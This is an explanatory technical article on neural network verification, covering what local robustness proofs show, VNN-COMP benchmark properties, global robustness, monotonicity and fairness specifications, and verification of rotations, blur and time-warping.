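# Specifications in neural network verification beyond local adversarial robustness

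## How to read a verification result and what local robustness proves

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove facts about trained neural networks. Testing checks a network's answers on a sample of inputs, whereas a verifier is a program that tries either to prove that the network gives an acceptable answer on every input in a stated set, usually an infinite one, or to find an input on which it does not. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025), the field began with small networks that control vehicles. It later took up image classifiers, where Szegedy and colleagues had found that pixel changes too small to see could change an accurate network's decision. Most proofs about image classifiers still concern this weakness, and it is easy to read too much into them.

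### Networks, specifications and verdicts

A verifier treats a network as a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In digit recognition, for example, the input can be a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers. The output is ten scores, and the highest score gives the predicted class.

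A specification for a network f consists of a set of allowed inputs P and a condition Q that the output f(x) must meet for every x in P. A counterexample is an x in P for which Q(f(x)) fails. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), include two toy networks, each with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The first computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has less tidy weights and looks like a slightly noisy version of the first, returning 3.049 for (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9). Suppose the specification requires the output to be at least as large as both inputs whenever the inputs are between 0 and 100. The second network meets this condition on (3, 2) and (4, 9), but (4, 93) is a counterexample because the network returns 92.79. A proof has to cover every pair in that range, including pairs a tester might never try.

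A verifier can return three verdicts: proved, counterexample found, or unknown. Unknown usually means that the verifier ran out of time or that its estimates were too loose to decide either way. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a specification that the network breaks. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

A verifier designed to be sound can still give wrong answers because of bugs in its code. VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which verifiers attempt a common set of problems, awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer. Despite this penalty, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong or unsupported answers from eight of the thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. Agate,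 an early prototype, had 955, and its developer attributes part of its poor performance to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second and had none.

Rounding makes verification results harder to interpret, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network computes with finite precision. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports counterexamples that violated the specification on one machine but not on another. The 2026 contest rules therefore separate clear violations from those that hold only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. A tool that finds a violation of the second kind still earns points, but the violation does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

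### Local robustness

Most of these results concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ if it predicts the same class for every x within distance ε of x₀. These inputs form an ℓp ball, where p specifies how distance is measured. Under ℓ∞, the usual choice, each pixel may change by at most ε independently of the others, so the ball is a box. Cordeiro and colleagues define local robustness differently, requiring that the whole output vector move by at most some δ rather than that the top class stay the same.

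Local robustness became the standard property because it doesn't require a mathematical definition of what the network should recognise. Defining which pictures show a dog is extremely hard, and, as Bollig remarks, anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Local robustness instead starts from a picture that a person has already labelled and extends that label to the picture's immediate surroundings. Convenience probably mattered just as much, since a dataset of 10,000 labelled images yields 10,000 specifications with no extra work, and a box is about the simplest input set that a verifier can handle.

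Suppose researchers report "verified on 900 of 1,000 digit images at ε = 0.1", with brightness running from 0 to 1. They have 900 separate proofs, each about one box around one image. They have no such proof for the other 100 images, where the verifier may have found a counterexample or run out of time, or the network may have misclassified the original image. The proofs also don't cover any image outside the 900 boxes.

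In each of those boxes, every pixel ranges over an interval of length at most 0.2, so a box fills at most about 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of the cube of all possible 784-pixel images. A box around a real digit fills even less, because the black background pixels can only get brighter. Together, nine hundred boxes fill at most roughly 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ of the cube.

This number is based on volume, which is a poor measure because nearly all of the cube is noise. An image made of 784 random brightness values looks like television static, for which no digit is the right answer, and nobody needs a guarantee there. Guarantees matter on the data manifold, meaning the inputs that the network will actually meet in use. The manifold has no precise mathematical definition for images, so the usual substitute, Cordeiro and colleagues explain, is the union of small regions around known examples. A more useful measure is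 how many new images fall inside that union. An ℓ∞ box excludes an image if even one pixel differs by 0.11 from the example at the box's center. Two people's handwritten sevens differ by nearly full brightness wherever one has ink and the other has paper, and the measurements discussed under perception tasks find that verified regions rarely contain test images.

The unverified images need as much care as the verified ones. Ladner and colleagues include figures for two classifiers of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at ε = 2/255. The narrower network classifies 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved it robust on 66.04% of the images and reached the 1,000-second limit on 6.58%. For the wider network, the figures are 85.37%, 60.28% and 14.33%. If the timeouts all fell on correctly classified images, about 11% of images have a counterexample for each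 network. The wider network's certified accuracy is then almost six points lower because more of its proofs were unfinished, and the gap may have little to do with how robust the networks are.

The choice of images also affects what a success rate means. The competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a basic method could already verify, to keep the problems hard. The success rate on such a set measures the verifier's performance and can't be used to estimate how often the network is robust.

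### ACAS Xu: inputs with a physical meaning

ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the lowest score decides the advice. The engineers behind the collision-avoidance software wrote requirements for it, and Property 3 is typical: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Guy Katz and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex, gave it as intervals:

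- distance to the intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction of the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians from straight ahead
- intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own, at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly opposite)
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, and intruder's speed at least 960

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest of the five scores.

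This specification contains no labelled example. Its region is also small, but every point in it is an encounter between two aircraft, so an engineer can question each line of the specification, for example by asking why the region stops at 1,800 feet. Nobody can question the edges of a pixel box in this way, because they don't correspond to anything in particular.

The benchmark has ten properties and 186 instances, where an instance is one property on one network with a time limit. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks, giving 180 instances, and properties 5 to 10 apply to one network each. A tool that solves all 186 instances has checked ten different requirements.

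### What the competition benchmarks check

VNN-COMP had 25 benchmarks in 2025 and 30 in 2026. Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of the 30 but do not sort them by property. The tally below is new and based on the proposers' descriptions, and another reader might classify one or two benchmarks differently.

| What the benchmark checks | Benchmarks | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, or same detected object, under small pixel changes | 8 (CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT, VGGNet16, CORA, Traffic Signs, YOLO, Challenging Certified Training) | 975 |
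| Same class across a region built from realistic changes | 3 (MetaRoom, Distribution Shifts, safeNLP) | 1,252 |
| A condition that comes from the application | 8 (ACAS Xu, NN4Sys, LinearizeNN, ml4acopf, LSNC-ReLU, Collins RUL, cersyve, cGAN) | 684 |
| Artificial or recycled problems that test the verifiers | 4 (SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU, TLL Verify Bench, Relusplitter) | 312 |
| No description yet | 7 | 395 |

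Eleven of the 23 described benchmarks require only that a network's answer stay constant around a known example. They contain 69% of the instances in all 23, but 1,080 of those come from a single text benchmark, safeNLP, so the number of benchmarks is a better guide to how common this requirement is.

Judging by the tally, richer properties appear mainly where the inputs have engineering meaning or where someone has attached an extra model to the network. In six of the eight application benchmarks, the inputs are quantities an engineer could name, such as electrical loads, sensor readings or the state of a controlled vehicle. The other two, cGAN and LinearizeNN, involve images, but a generator network placed in front produces the pixels from a distance or a position plus a few extra numbers. No described benchmark that starts from raw pixels requires more than constancy. The closest is YOLO,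 an object detector, where at least one bounding box must keep finding the same object.

The sample is small and self-selected, and the α,β-CROWN team alone proposed seven of the 23. The extra models also have more than one cause. The proposers of ml4acopf, a power-grid benchmark, built the constraint check into the network because the competition's query language had no sine or cosine. Four of the five benchmarks new in 2026 exist only in that language's successor. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes how the successor extends to queries about several networks or several runs of one network. Some richer properties may have been missing earlier because the older language couldn't express them. But I would guess the deeper reason is that the application benchmarks come from settings where somebody can work out from the input what an acceptable output is. In a power grid,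 for example, the power flowing into a node has to match the power flowing out, but there is no such rule for raw pixels.

### What local robustness takes for granted

Local robustness alone does not require the network's predictions to be correct. A network that classifies every image as a 7 is robust everywhere, so a robustness figure means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

A local robustness specification also assumes that the true class stays the same throughout the ball. If the ball around a sloppily written 4 contains images that people would read as a 9, any network that meets the specification must misclassify some of the images in the ball.

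Benchmark designers mostly take the perturbation radius ε from earlier benchmarks or tune it for difficulty, and the results depend heavily on it. α,β-CROWN proved one small network trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, robust on 294 of about 1,000 images at ε = 0.03 but on only 96 at ε = 0.05. Neither value corresponds to any known tolerance of a camera or a scanner.

Those two counts come from *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), in which Afzal, Gupta and colleagues set out to measure how often the assumption of a constant class fails. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would also accept the network's new answer for the altered image. They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks at both values of ε and on three CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.03, with 1,000 random images from each dataset. In place of an expert they used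 a panel of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30% of the panel chose.

Their headline false-positive rates are 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but each matches the counts for a single network. Pooling all their runs gives 5.7% and 3.4%. They then checked one network from each dataset by hand, at ε = 0.03. On the MNIST network, 13 of the 48 counterexamples that the panel had classified as false positives were genuine errors, and 44 of the 647 it had classified as genuine errors were false positives. That makes 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%. The paper reports 12.86%, which doesn't match its own counts. The corrected rate for the CIFAR-10 network is 5.7%. The panel evidently only roughly approximates human judgment, and it underestimated the false-positive rate on both networks.

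Afzal and colleagues also tried a looser specification, which lets the network give any label that the panel accepts for the original image. On the same MNIST network, the hand-checked false-positive rate fell to 3.2%. They conclude that standard local robustness can be too conservative, so that verifiers fail to clear networks that an expert would trust. Their counts support a weaker conclusion, because the number of proved images rose only from 294 to 307 on that network and from 1,572 to 1,682 over all six MNIST runs. For at least 44 of the 79 images with a doubtful counterexample, the verifier found a genuine error in the same box under the looser specification.

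## How to specify global robustness, monotonicity and fairness

Local robustness specifications take the right answer from labelled images. Inputs away from those images have no label to check against, but some requirements still make sense for them. For example, two almost identical inputs should get the same class, and raising an applicant's income should not lower their credit score.

Global robustness, monotonicity and fairness requirements compare a network's outputs on two inputs. A counterexample is therefore a pair of inputs, neither of which violates the requirement on its own. Computer scientists call a requirement that compares two or more runs a hyperproperty. These three are also global, because they cover every pair of inputs in a domain, such as all greyscale images of a given size.

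### Checking two runs with a verifier built for one

Most verifiers expect a box of inputs, one network and a condition on its output. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, fit a comparison of two runs into this form by building a larger network:

1. A small network takes a box of plain numbers and turns them into a pair of inputs with the required relation, such as being close together.
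2. Two copies of the network under test process one input each.
3. Another small network combines the results into a single number, which is negative exactly when the pair breaks the requirement.

The verifier then has an ordinary task, which is to prove that this number is never negative anywhere in the box.

Boetius and Leue construct the two small networks by hand instead of training them, so that they are exact. The first network generates all pairs of images within ε of each other. It takes an image x and a shift t, with each coordinate of t between −ε and ε, and outputs x and x + t, clipped to the allowed brightness range. Clipping needs only a minimum and a maximum, and ReLU can compute both, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The testing network can express logic in the same way, with a minimum for "and" and a maximum for "or". Any verifier that accepts arbitrary network graphs, such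 as α,β-CROWN, can handle the resulting network.

This doubles the size of the network, and a verifier can easily overestimate how much the two copies' outputs differ. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network with two hidden neurons. If both copies receive the same input, their outputs are identical, but a verifier that bounds each output separately and then subtracts can conclude only that they differ by at most 1. TwoSafe, the paper's tool, also propagates a bound on the difference from layer to layer, and on this example it gets exactly 0.

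### Why the obvious definition fails

The obvious way to make local robustness global is to require it everywhere:

for all x, x′ in the domain: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

On a connected domain, only a constant classifier can meet this condition. Suppose a network classifies one image as a 7 and another as a 1. We can blend the first image into the second in steps that change no pixel by more than ε. The class must change between two neighbouring images in this sequence, and those two images form a counterexample. With ε = 0.1 and brightness from 0 to 1, ten steps are always enough. More training can't help, because the argument applies to every network that outputs more than one class.

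### Four repairs

Boetius and Leue formalise two repairs from earlier work. One limits the scores instead of the class, so that if two inputs differ by at most ε in every coordinate, each score may differ by at most δ. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that users of a classifier want the class to stay the same instead. Limiting the scores does restrict when the class can change, though. If no score changes by more than δ, the winning class can change only if its score was ahead of the runner-up's by 2δ or less.

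The other repair gives the network an extra class that means "not robust here". A pair passes if both inputs get the same ordinary class or if at least one gets the extra class. Inputs classified as 7 then have to lie more than ε from inputs classified as 1, with "not robust" inputs in between. These can be noise images that never occur in use. However, a network that gives every input the extra class also passes, so a proof means little without the share of real inputs that get an ordinary class.

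Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the network's own confidence instead. To compute it, raise e to the power of each score and divide the largest result by the sum of them all. For a confidence threshold τ, their condition is:

for all x, x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > τ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

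This is the asymmetric form of confidence-based global robustness, because it requires the network to be confident on only one of the two inputs. The TwoSafe paper adds a symmetric form, which applies only when conf(f(x′)) > τ as well.

A one-dimensional example from the TwoSafe paper shows that the symmetric form can hold when the asymmetric form fails. The input is a single number x, and the two classes have scores x and 0. The first class wins when x is positive, with confidence eˣ / (eˣ + 1). This reaches 0.75 at x = ln 3, or about 1.1, and by symmetry the second class reaches 0.75 at about −1.1. With ε = 1.5, the symmetric form holds because confident inputs of different classes are at least about 2.2 apart. The asymmetric form fails because x = 1.1 belongs to the first class with confidence just over 0.75, while x = −0.4, exactly 1.5 away, belongs to the second with confidence of about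 0.6.

The choice between the symmetric and asymmetric forms depends on how the system handles low-confidence answers. If it rejects them or passes them to a person, the symmetric form covers every answer that the system acts on. If it acts on them too, an attacker can still turn a high-confidence "dog" into a low-confidence "cat", and only the asymmetric form rules this out.

Both forms also depend on the scale of the scores. Halving both scores in the example changes no decisions, but the confidence reaches 0.75 only at about 2.2. The asymmetric form then holds at ε = 1.5, although the classifier's decisions are no more robust than before.

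### What verifiers have proved

The 2024 tool runs two copies of a network in an existing verifier, Marabou, and approximates the confidence formula with line segments. The 2024 paper describes networks of up to 50 neurons, while the TwoSafe paper says the tool scaled to 15 ReLU neurons. On a network trained to predict credit risk, Athavale and colleagues proved the asymmetric form for confidence above 0.75, even at large distances, and found counterexamples below 0.7.

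They also report that three other networks are safe for all confidence values above 0.5. This is less impressive than it sounds because two of the networks have only two classes, so their confidence is above 0.5 on every input except an exact tie. For these two, the asymmetric form at a threshold of 0.5 therefore reduces to the obvious definition, which only a constant classifier can meet. If the proofs include that threshold, these two networks' decisions can't depend on any continuous input.

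TwoSafe handles much larger networks. The table gives its results for an ACAS Xu network and two others, LHC and HAR, with a limit of two hours per proof. LHC is a particle classifier for CERN with 16 inputs and 80 ReLU neurons. HAR recognises human activities, such as walking, from 561 sensor features and has 500 neurons.

| Network | ε | Confidence τ | Asymmetric form | Symmetric form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
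| LHC | 0.001 | 0.6 and 0.7 | timeout | timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 2.4 s | proved, 5.4 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 to 0.99 | proved, 1.4 to 2.4 s | proved, 6 to 12 s |
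| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.7 | out of memory | timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | timeout | timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved, 2.5 s | proved, 7.2 s |

The 2024 tool proved none of these cases. It timed out, ran out of memory or reported counterexamples that turned out to be false.

The perturbations are small. HAR's features range from −1 to 1, so even the larger ε is only 1/200 of the range, although all 561 features may change at once. The proofs at high confidence thresholds are weaker because they cover fewer inputs. Any pair that violates the symmetric form also violates the asymmetric form at the same threshold, so the counterexample for HAR also shows that the asymmetric form is false at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6, which was one of the unfinished cases.

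For LHC and HAR, "global" means the full normalised input range. For ACAS Xu, it means one operating region, where the distance is between 0.6 and 0.6799 on the normalised scale and each speed is within a band of width 0.05. The proof covers only this region, which roughly corresponds to a fast aircraft and a slow, distant intruder.

If no input in the region reaches the confidence threshold, the condition never applies and the proof is vacuous. TwoSafe quickly checks for confident inputs, and Athavale and colleagues report that it found some on every network except ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu may have none, because its scores represent the costs of the possible manoeuvres and were never meant to be read as probabilities. The manoeuvre with the lowest score is chosen. A user can guard against vacuous proofs by using the verifier to search for an input above the threshold, or by counting how many test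 inputs exceed it.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the confidence threshold instead of choosing it in advance. They define confidence as the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores, and their tool VHAGaR searches for the smallest gap at which a given perturbation can never change the class. The perturbation can be an ℓ∞ change or one of six others, such as a change in brightness. VHAGaR raises its lower bound on the smallest gap when it finds successful attacks, and lowers its upper bound through proofs.

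One experiment tested whether a black 3 × 3 square in the middle of a digit image could change its classification from 2 to 3. VHAGaR found the exact threshold within three hours, while Marabou's two bounds were still 86.6 apart. Across all the experiments, the average gap was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. Because the search includes images of pure noise, the threshold is safe for real images but may be much higher than necessary for them.

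### Monotonicity, and a formula that says too much

A network is monotone in one of its inputs if raising that input, while the others stay fixed, never moves the output in the wrong direction. For an output that must not rise when input i rises, the condition is:

for all x, x′: if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and x′ₖ = xₖ for every other input k, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).

The formula in Boetius and Leue's paper omits the condition that all other inputs stay fixed. It requires only x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, and the network that generates the input pairs also lets the other inputs vary freely. The formula is therefore much stronger than the ordinary monotonicity described in their text. If two inputs have the same xᵢ, the condition holds in both directions, so neither output may exceed the other and the two must be equal. This means the output can depend only on xᵢ.

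Suppose a network computes credit risk as debt minus income. This is monotone in the intended sense, since more income means less risk for any given debt. But the formula also compares applicants with different debts. An applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.1 has risk −0.2, while one with income 0.4 and debt 0.9 has risk 0.5. Both income and risk are higher for the second applicant, so a verifier would report a counterexample.

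A simple fix is to have the generating network take one full input plus a single alternative value for input i, put the smaller of the two values in the first copy and the larger in the second, and pass all other inputs to both copies unchanged. This mistake is fairly easy to spot because the counterexample shows that the debts differ. A formula that requires too little is more dangerous, since the verifier returns a proof and there is no counterexample to inspect.

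### Fairness

Dependency fairness requires the same decision for any two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex. If the attribute has several values, Boetius and Leue use one copy of the network for each value and require all the copies to agree. Allowing the other attributes to differ slightly brings back the problem with global robustness, because a chain of small steps can again connect any two inputs. Athavale and colleagues therefore add a confidence threshold here too.

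They proved their credit-risk network fair with respect to sex and age at a confidence threshold of 0.5, and each proof took about 10 seconds. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants will reoffend, the tool found a pair of inputs with different ethnicities and different predictions, where the network's confidence in one prediction was 0.969. It proved fairness only for confidence above 0.999, which took almost three hours. The paper doesn't report how many defendants receive a prediction that confident.

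A network can satisfy dependency fairness simply by never receiving the protected attribute. Boetius and Leue call the criterion overly simplistic for this reason. Suppose a lender computes

score = 0.6 × income + 0.4 × postcode value

and approves applications that score at least 0.5. Two applicants both have an income of 0.5, but one lives in a postcode with value 0.8 and the other in one with value 0.3. Their scores are 0.62 and 0.42, so the lender approves the first and refuses the second. Sex appears nowhere in the formula, so dependency fairness holds. If women live more often in the postcodes with low values, the lender will still refuse them more often.

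Group fairness addresses this outcome directly. One common version requires the approval rates for men and women to be equal or nearly equal. Suppose every applicant has an income of 0.5, and 80% of the men but only 40% of the women live in the better postcode. The approval rates are then 80% and 40%. If half of each group lived there, the same formula would give both groups a rate of 50%. Group fairness therefore depends on who applies, so a specification can't express it using only conditions that must hold for every input. The specification also needs a probability distribution over inputs, and a proof based on last year's applicants may not hold for this year's.

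Most work on verifying fairness divides the input domain into pieces. Fairify (Biswas and Rajan, 2023) splits it by the categorical inputs and handles only classifiers with two classes, according to Athavale and colleagues (2024). FairQuant (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2025) also splits the domain but reports a lower bound on the percentage of inputs that the network treats fairly. Athavale and colleagues point out that this is not a guarantee for the whole domain. The percentage also measures a share of the input space rather than of applicants, who may be concentrated in the part that FairQuant could not certify.

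### Writing these specifications down

VNN-LIB 1.0, the query language that most verifiers share, can refer to only one network with one input and one output, so users who wanted to compare two runs had to merge two copies of the network into a single file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier can't detect that the two halves are identical, so it can't reuse results about one for the other, and that the file it checks is no longer the one the user will deploy.

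In VNN-LIB 2.0, published in May 2026, a query can state that one network is a copy of another. Without the version line and the input ranges, the credit-risk example looks like this, with income as input 0 and debt as input 1:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
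(assert (>= V[0] X[0]))
(assert (== V[1] X[1]))
(assert (> W[0] Y[0]))
```

The assertions describe a violation, in which income is at least as high, debt is the same and risk is higher. The network is monotone if no values satisfy all three. Deleting the second assertion gives Boetius and Leue's formula.

The new version also lets users declare two networks with the same structure but different weights, which helps them check that a compressed network still behaves like the original. They can refer to values inside a network and state which number format the verifier should assume. The new version cannot express probabilities, so users still cannot specify group fairness.

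Two higher-level languages save users from writing such queries by hand. CAISAR translates specifications that involve several networks into queries for nine existing verification tools (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025, *The CAISAR Platform*). Vehicle supports fewer tools but can connect a proof about a network to a proof about the larger system around it (described in Cordeiro and colleagues).

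## How to specify realistic changes to images and text

Most of the image specifications so far limit how much each pixel may change, independently of the others. In real images, changes to different pixels are usually related. When a cloud covers the sun, all the pixels get darker, and when a camera tilts, each pixel takes its value from a neighbouring part of the scene. Specifying such changes requires a different perturbation set, the set of changed versions of an input for which the network's answer must stay the same.

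### Why boxes fit real changes badly

Suppose a change in lighting adds the same amount b to all 784 pixels of a digit image, with b between −0.1 and 0.1. Ignoring clipping at black and white, the changed images form a line segment. The ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.1 contains this segment, so a proof for the ball also covers the lighting change. But the ball also contains every image in which some pixels get brighter and others darker by up to 0.1. It has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶, and the segment touches two of them. A network can classify every image on the segment correctly and still fail elsewhere in the ball, in which case the verifier returns a counterexample that this lighting change cannot produce.

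*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) tests independent pixel noise separately from changes in brightness and contrast, which are certain to occur with an outdoor camera. Its network was highly sensitive to the noise and slightly less vulnerable to the brightness and contrast changes.

A box is a much worse fit for rotation. A 10° turn moves a pixel 14 pixels from the centre by about 2.4 pixels (14 × 0.175 radians). Pen strokes in small digit images are only a few pixels wide, so a pixel at a sharp edge can go from full ink to blank paper. An ℓ∞ ball that contains the rotated digit therefore needs an ε close to 1, and a ball of that size contains nearly every image, including all the other digits. A box with a separate range for each pixel is smaller, because pixels in blank areas stay blank, but it still lets each pixel near an edge switch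 between ink and paper independently of the others.

### How to verify a rotation

A geometric perturbation is a change such as rotation, scaling or translation that a few parameters describe. Verifiers handle it in roughly five steps:

1. Choose the parameters and their ranges, such as an angle θ between −30° and 30°.
2. Write each pixel of the changed image as a function of the parameters. For a rotation, turn the pixel's position back by θ to find where in the original image its value comes from. This point usually falls between pixels, so take a weighted average of the four pixels around it, in which nearer pixels count for more.
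3. Find lower and upper bounds on each pixel that hold for every θ in the range.
4. Split the range into pieces, such as 60 pieces of 1°, and compute separate bounds for each piece.
5. Run the verifier on every piece. The image counts as proved only if all the pieces do.

The third step is the hard one, because pixel values follow irregular curves as the angle changes. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a tool that bounds each curve between two sloping lines. In the paper's example, a digit rotates by up to 45° (0.785 radians), and one pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles θ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. DeepG finds the straight line that never goes above these five points and is as close to them as possible, which is 1.07 − 0.90θ. The true curve might still dip below this line between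 the samples, so DeepG computes a limit on how fast the value can change with the angle, and uses it to show that the curve is never more than 0.10 below the line. Lowering the line by that amount gives 0.97 − 0.90θ, a valid lower bound at every angle in the range.

A box would have to allow this pixel any value from 0.44 to 0.98 at every angle, whereas the sloping line rules out values below 0.88 at 0.1 radians. The bounds also preserve much of how the pixels change together, because all the pixels share the same θ. Balunović and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same networks. The percentages are calculated over only the correctly classified images among 100 test images.

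| Dataset | Range of changes | Proved with boxes | Proved with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation ±30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | translation ±2 pixels in both directions | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 0% | 54.2% |

For the MNIST translations, DeepG proved 77% of images robust when the network had trained on both shifted images and adversarial noise, but only 12% with standard training. Trying 100 random translations of each image made the first network fail on only 1% of images, which leaves 22% undecided.

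Combining changes is expensive because the pieces multiply. If one parameter needs 60 pieces, three such parameters need 216,000.

### What has improved since DeepG

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, replaced each straight line with a bent one made of two segments. Together with a more exact network verifier, this raised the share of MNIST images proved robust to rotations of ±30° from 87.8% to 92.9%. More than half of the gain came from the verifier, since straight lines with the same verifier reached 90.8%. Bent lines helped more when the range of angles was not split, raising the share of images proved robust to rotations of ±10° from 20% to 48% on a small convolutional network.

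Finer splitting helped even more. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, which computes DeepG's lines with direct formulas on a graphics processor. On the ±30° MNIST task, it verifies 86 of the first 100 test images with 6° pieces and 98 with 1° pieces. The network misclassifies the other two. DeepG also verifies 98 with 1° pieces, but it takes 211 seconds per image, compared with 0.4 for Super-DeepG.

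For CIFAR-10 rotations of ±10°, both tools prove robustness for 65 of 100 images. That is 87.8% of the 74 images that the network classifies correctly, the same share that Balunović and colleagues reported in 2019. The time per image fell from about 40 minutes to 2 seconds. This speed makes larger networks feasible, although the results on them are still modest. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG proved robustness for 18 of 100 images under rotations of ±5°.

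Boxes can work if the range of rotations is split into enough pieces. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, built a box-based verifier fast enough to use during training, and applied it to image classifiers and a self-driving network. Cohen and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 network trained for this purpose, and it verified 63.2% of 10,000 images for rotations of ±10°. It split the range into 100,000 pieces of 0.0002° for each image and took about a second per image. On a network without that training, it verified only 23%, while Super-DeepG verified 65%.

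Users can also place the transformation in front of the network as extra layers, so that the rotation angle becomes the input and ordinary verifiers can handle rotations. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) credits this approach to an earlier tool, Semantify-NN. However, the verifier then bounds every sine, product and maximum separately, and the errors add up. Super-DeepG avoids most of this error by computing bounds for the whole rotation beforehand and putting them into a single first layer.

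All of these tools give deterministic proofs that hold for every angle in the range. Randomized smoothing gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. It builds a new classifier that takes a vote over many randomly changed copies of the input, then uses statistics to show that a limited change to the input would not alter the result of the vote. The guarantee has a small chosen probability of being wrong, such as 0.1%, and it applies to the voting classifier, not the original network. This may be acceptable for a photo app, but Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, rule it out for their intended use in detecting runways.

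### Blur, filters and time-warping

Placing the change in front of the network also works for sound and medical signals. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriS, a tool for changes that affect many input values in a coordinated way. One group applies the same filter everywhere, as motion blur does to an image or an echo does to a recording. The other group shifts different parts of the input by different amounts. Time-warping, for example, speeds up some parts of a signal and slows down others.

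For a filter, VeriS first computes the fully filtered version of the input, and then uses one number z between 0 and 1 to mix it with the original:

changed input = (1 − z) × original + z × filtered.

If the original is (1, 2, 3, 4) and the filtered version is (1, 2.5, 4, 3), then z = 0.5 gives (1, 2.25, 3.5, 3.5). A single linear layer can compute this for any z, so the verifier only has to search one dimension, no matter how long the recording is. However, an image halfway between sharp and blurred is a double exposure of the two, which differs from the blur of a camera that moved half as far, so a proof for all z between 0 and 1 doesn't cover all shorter blurs.

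Duong and colleagues tested VeriS on 5,508 problems from image classification, spoken keywords and heart recordings. They report that it "successfully verifies 78%" of the specifications, but this figure includes the ones it disproved. The detailed results in their September 2025 draft break down as follows:

| Type of change | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, including motion blur | 2,582 | 760 | 222 |
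| Time-warping | 947 | 0 | 997 |
| All problems | 3,529 (64%) | 760 (14%) | 1,219 (22%) |

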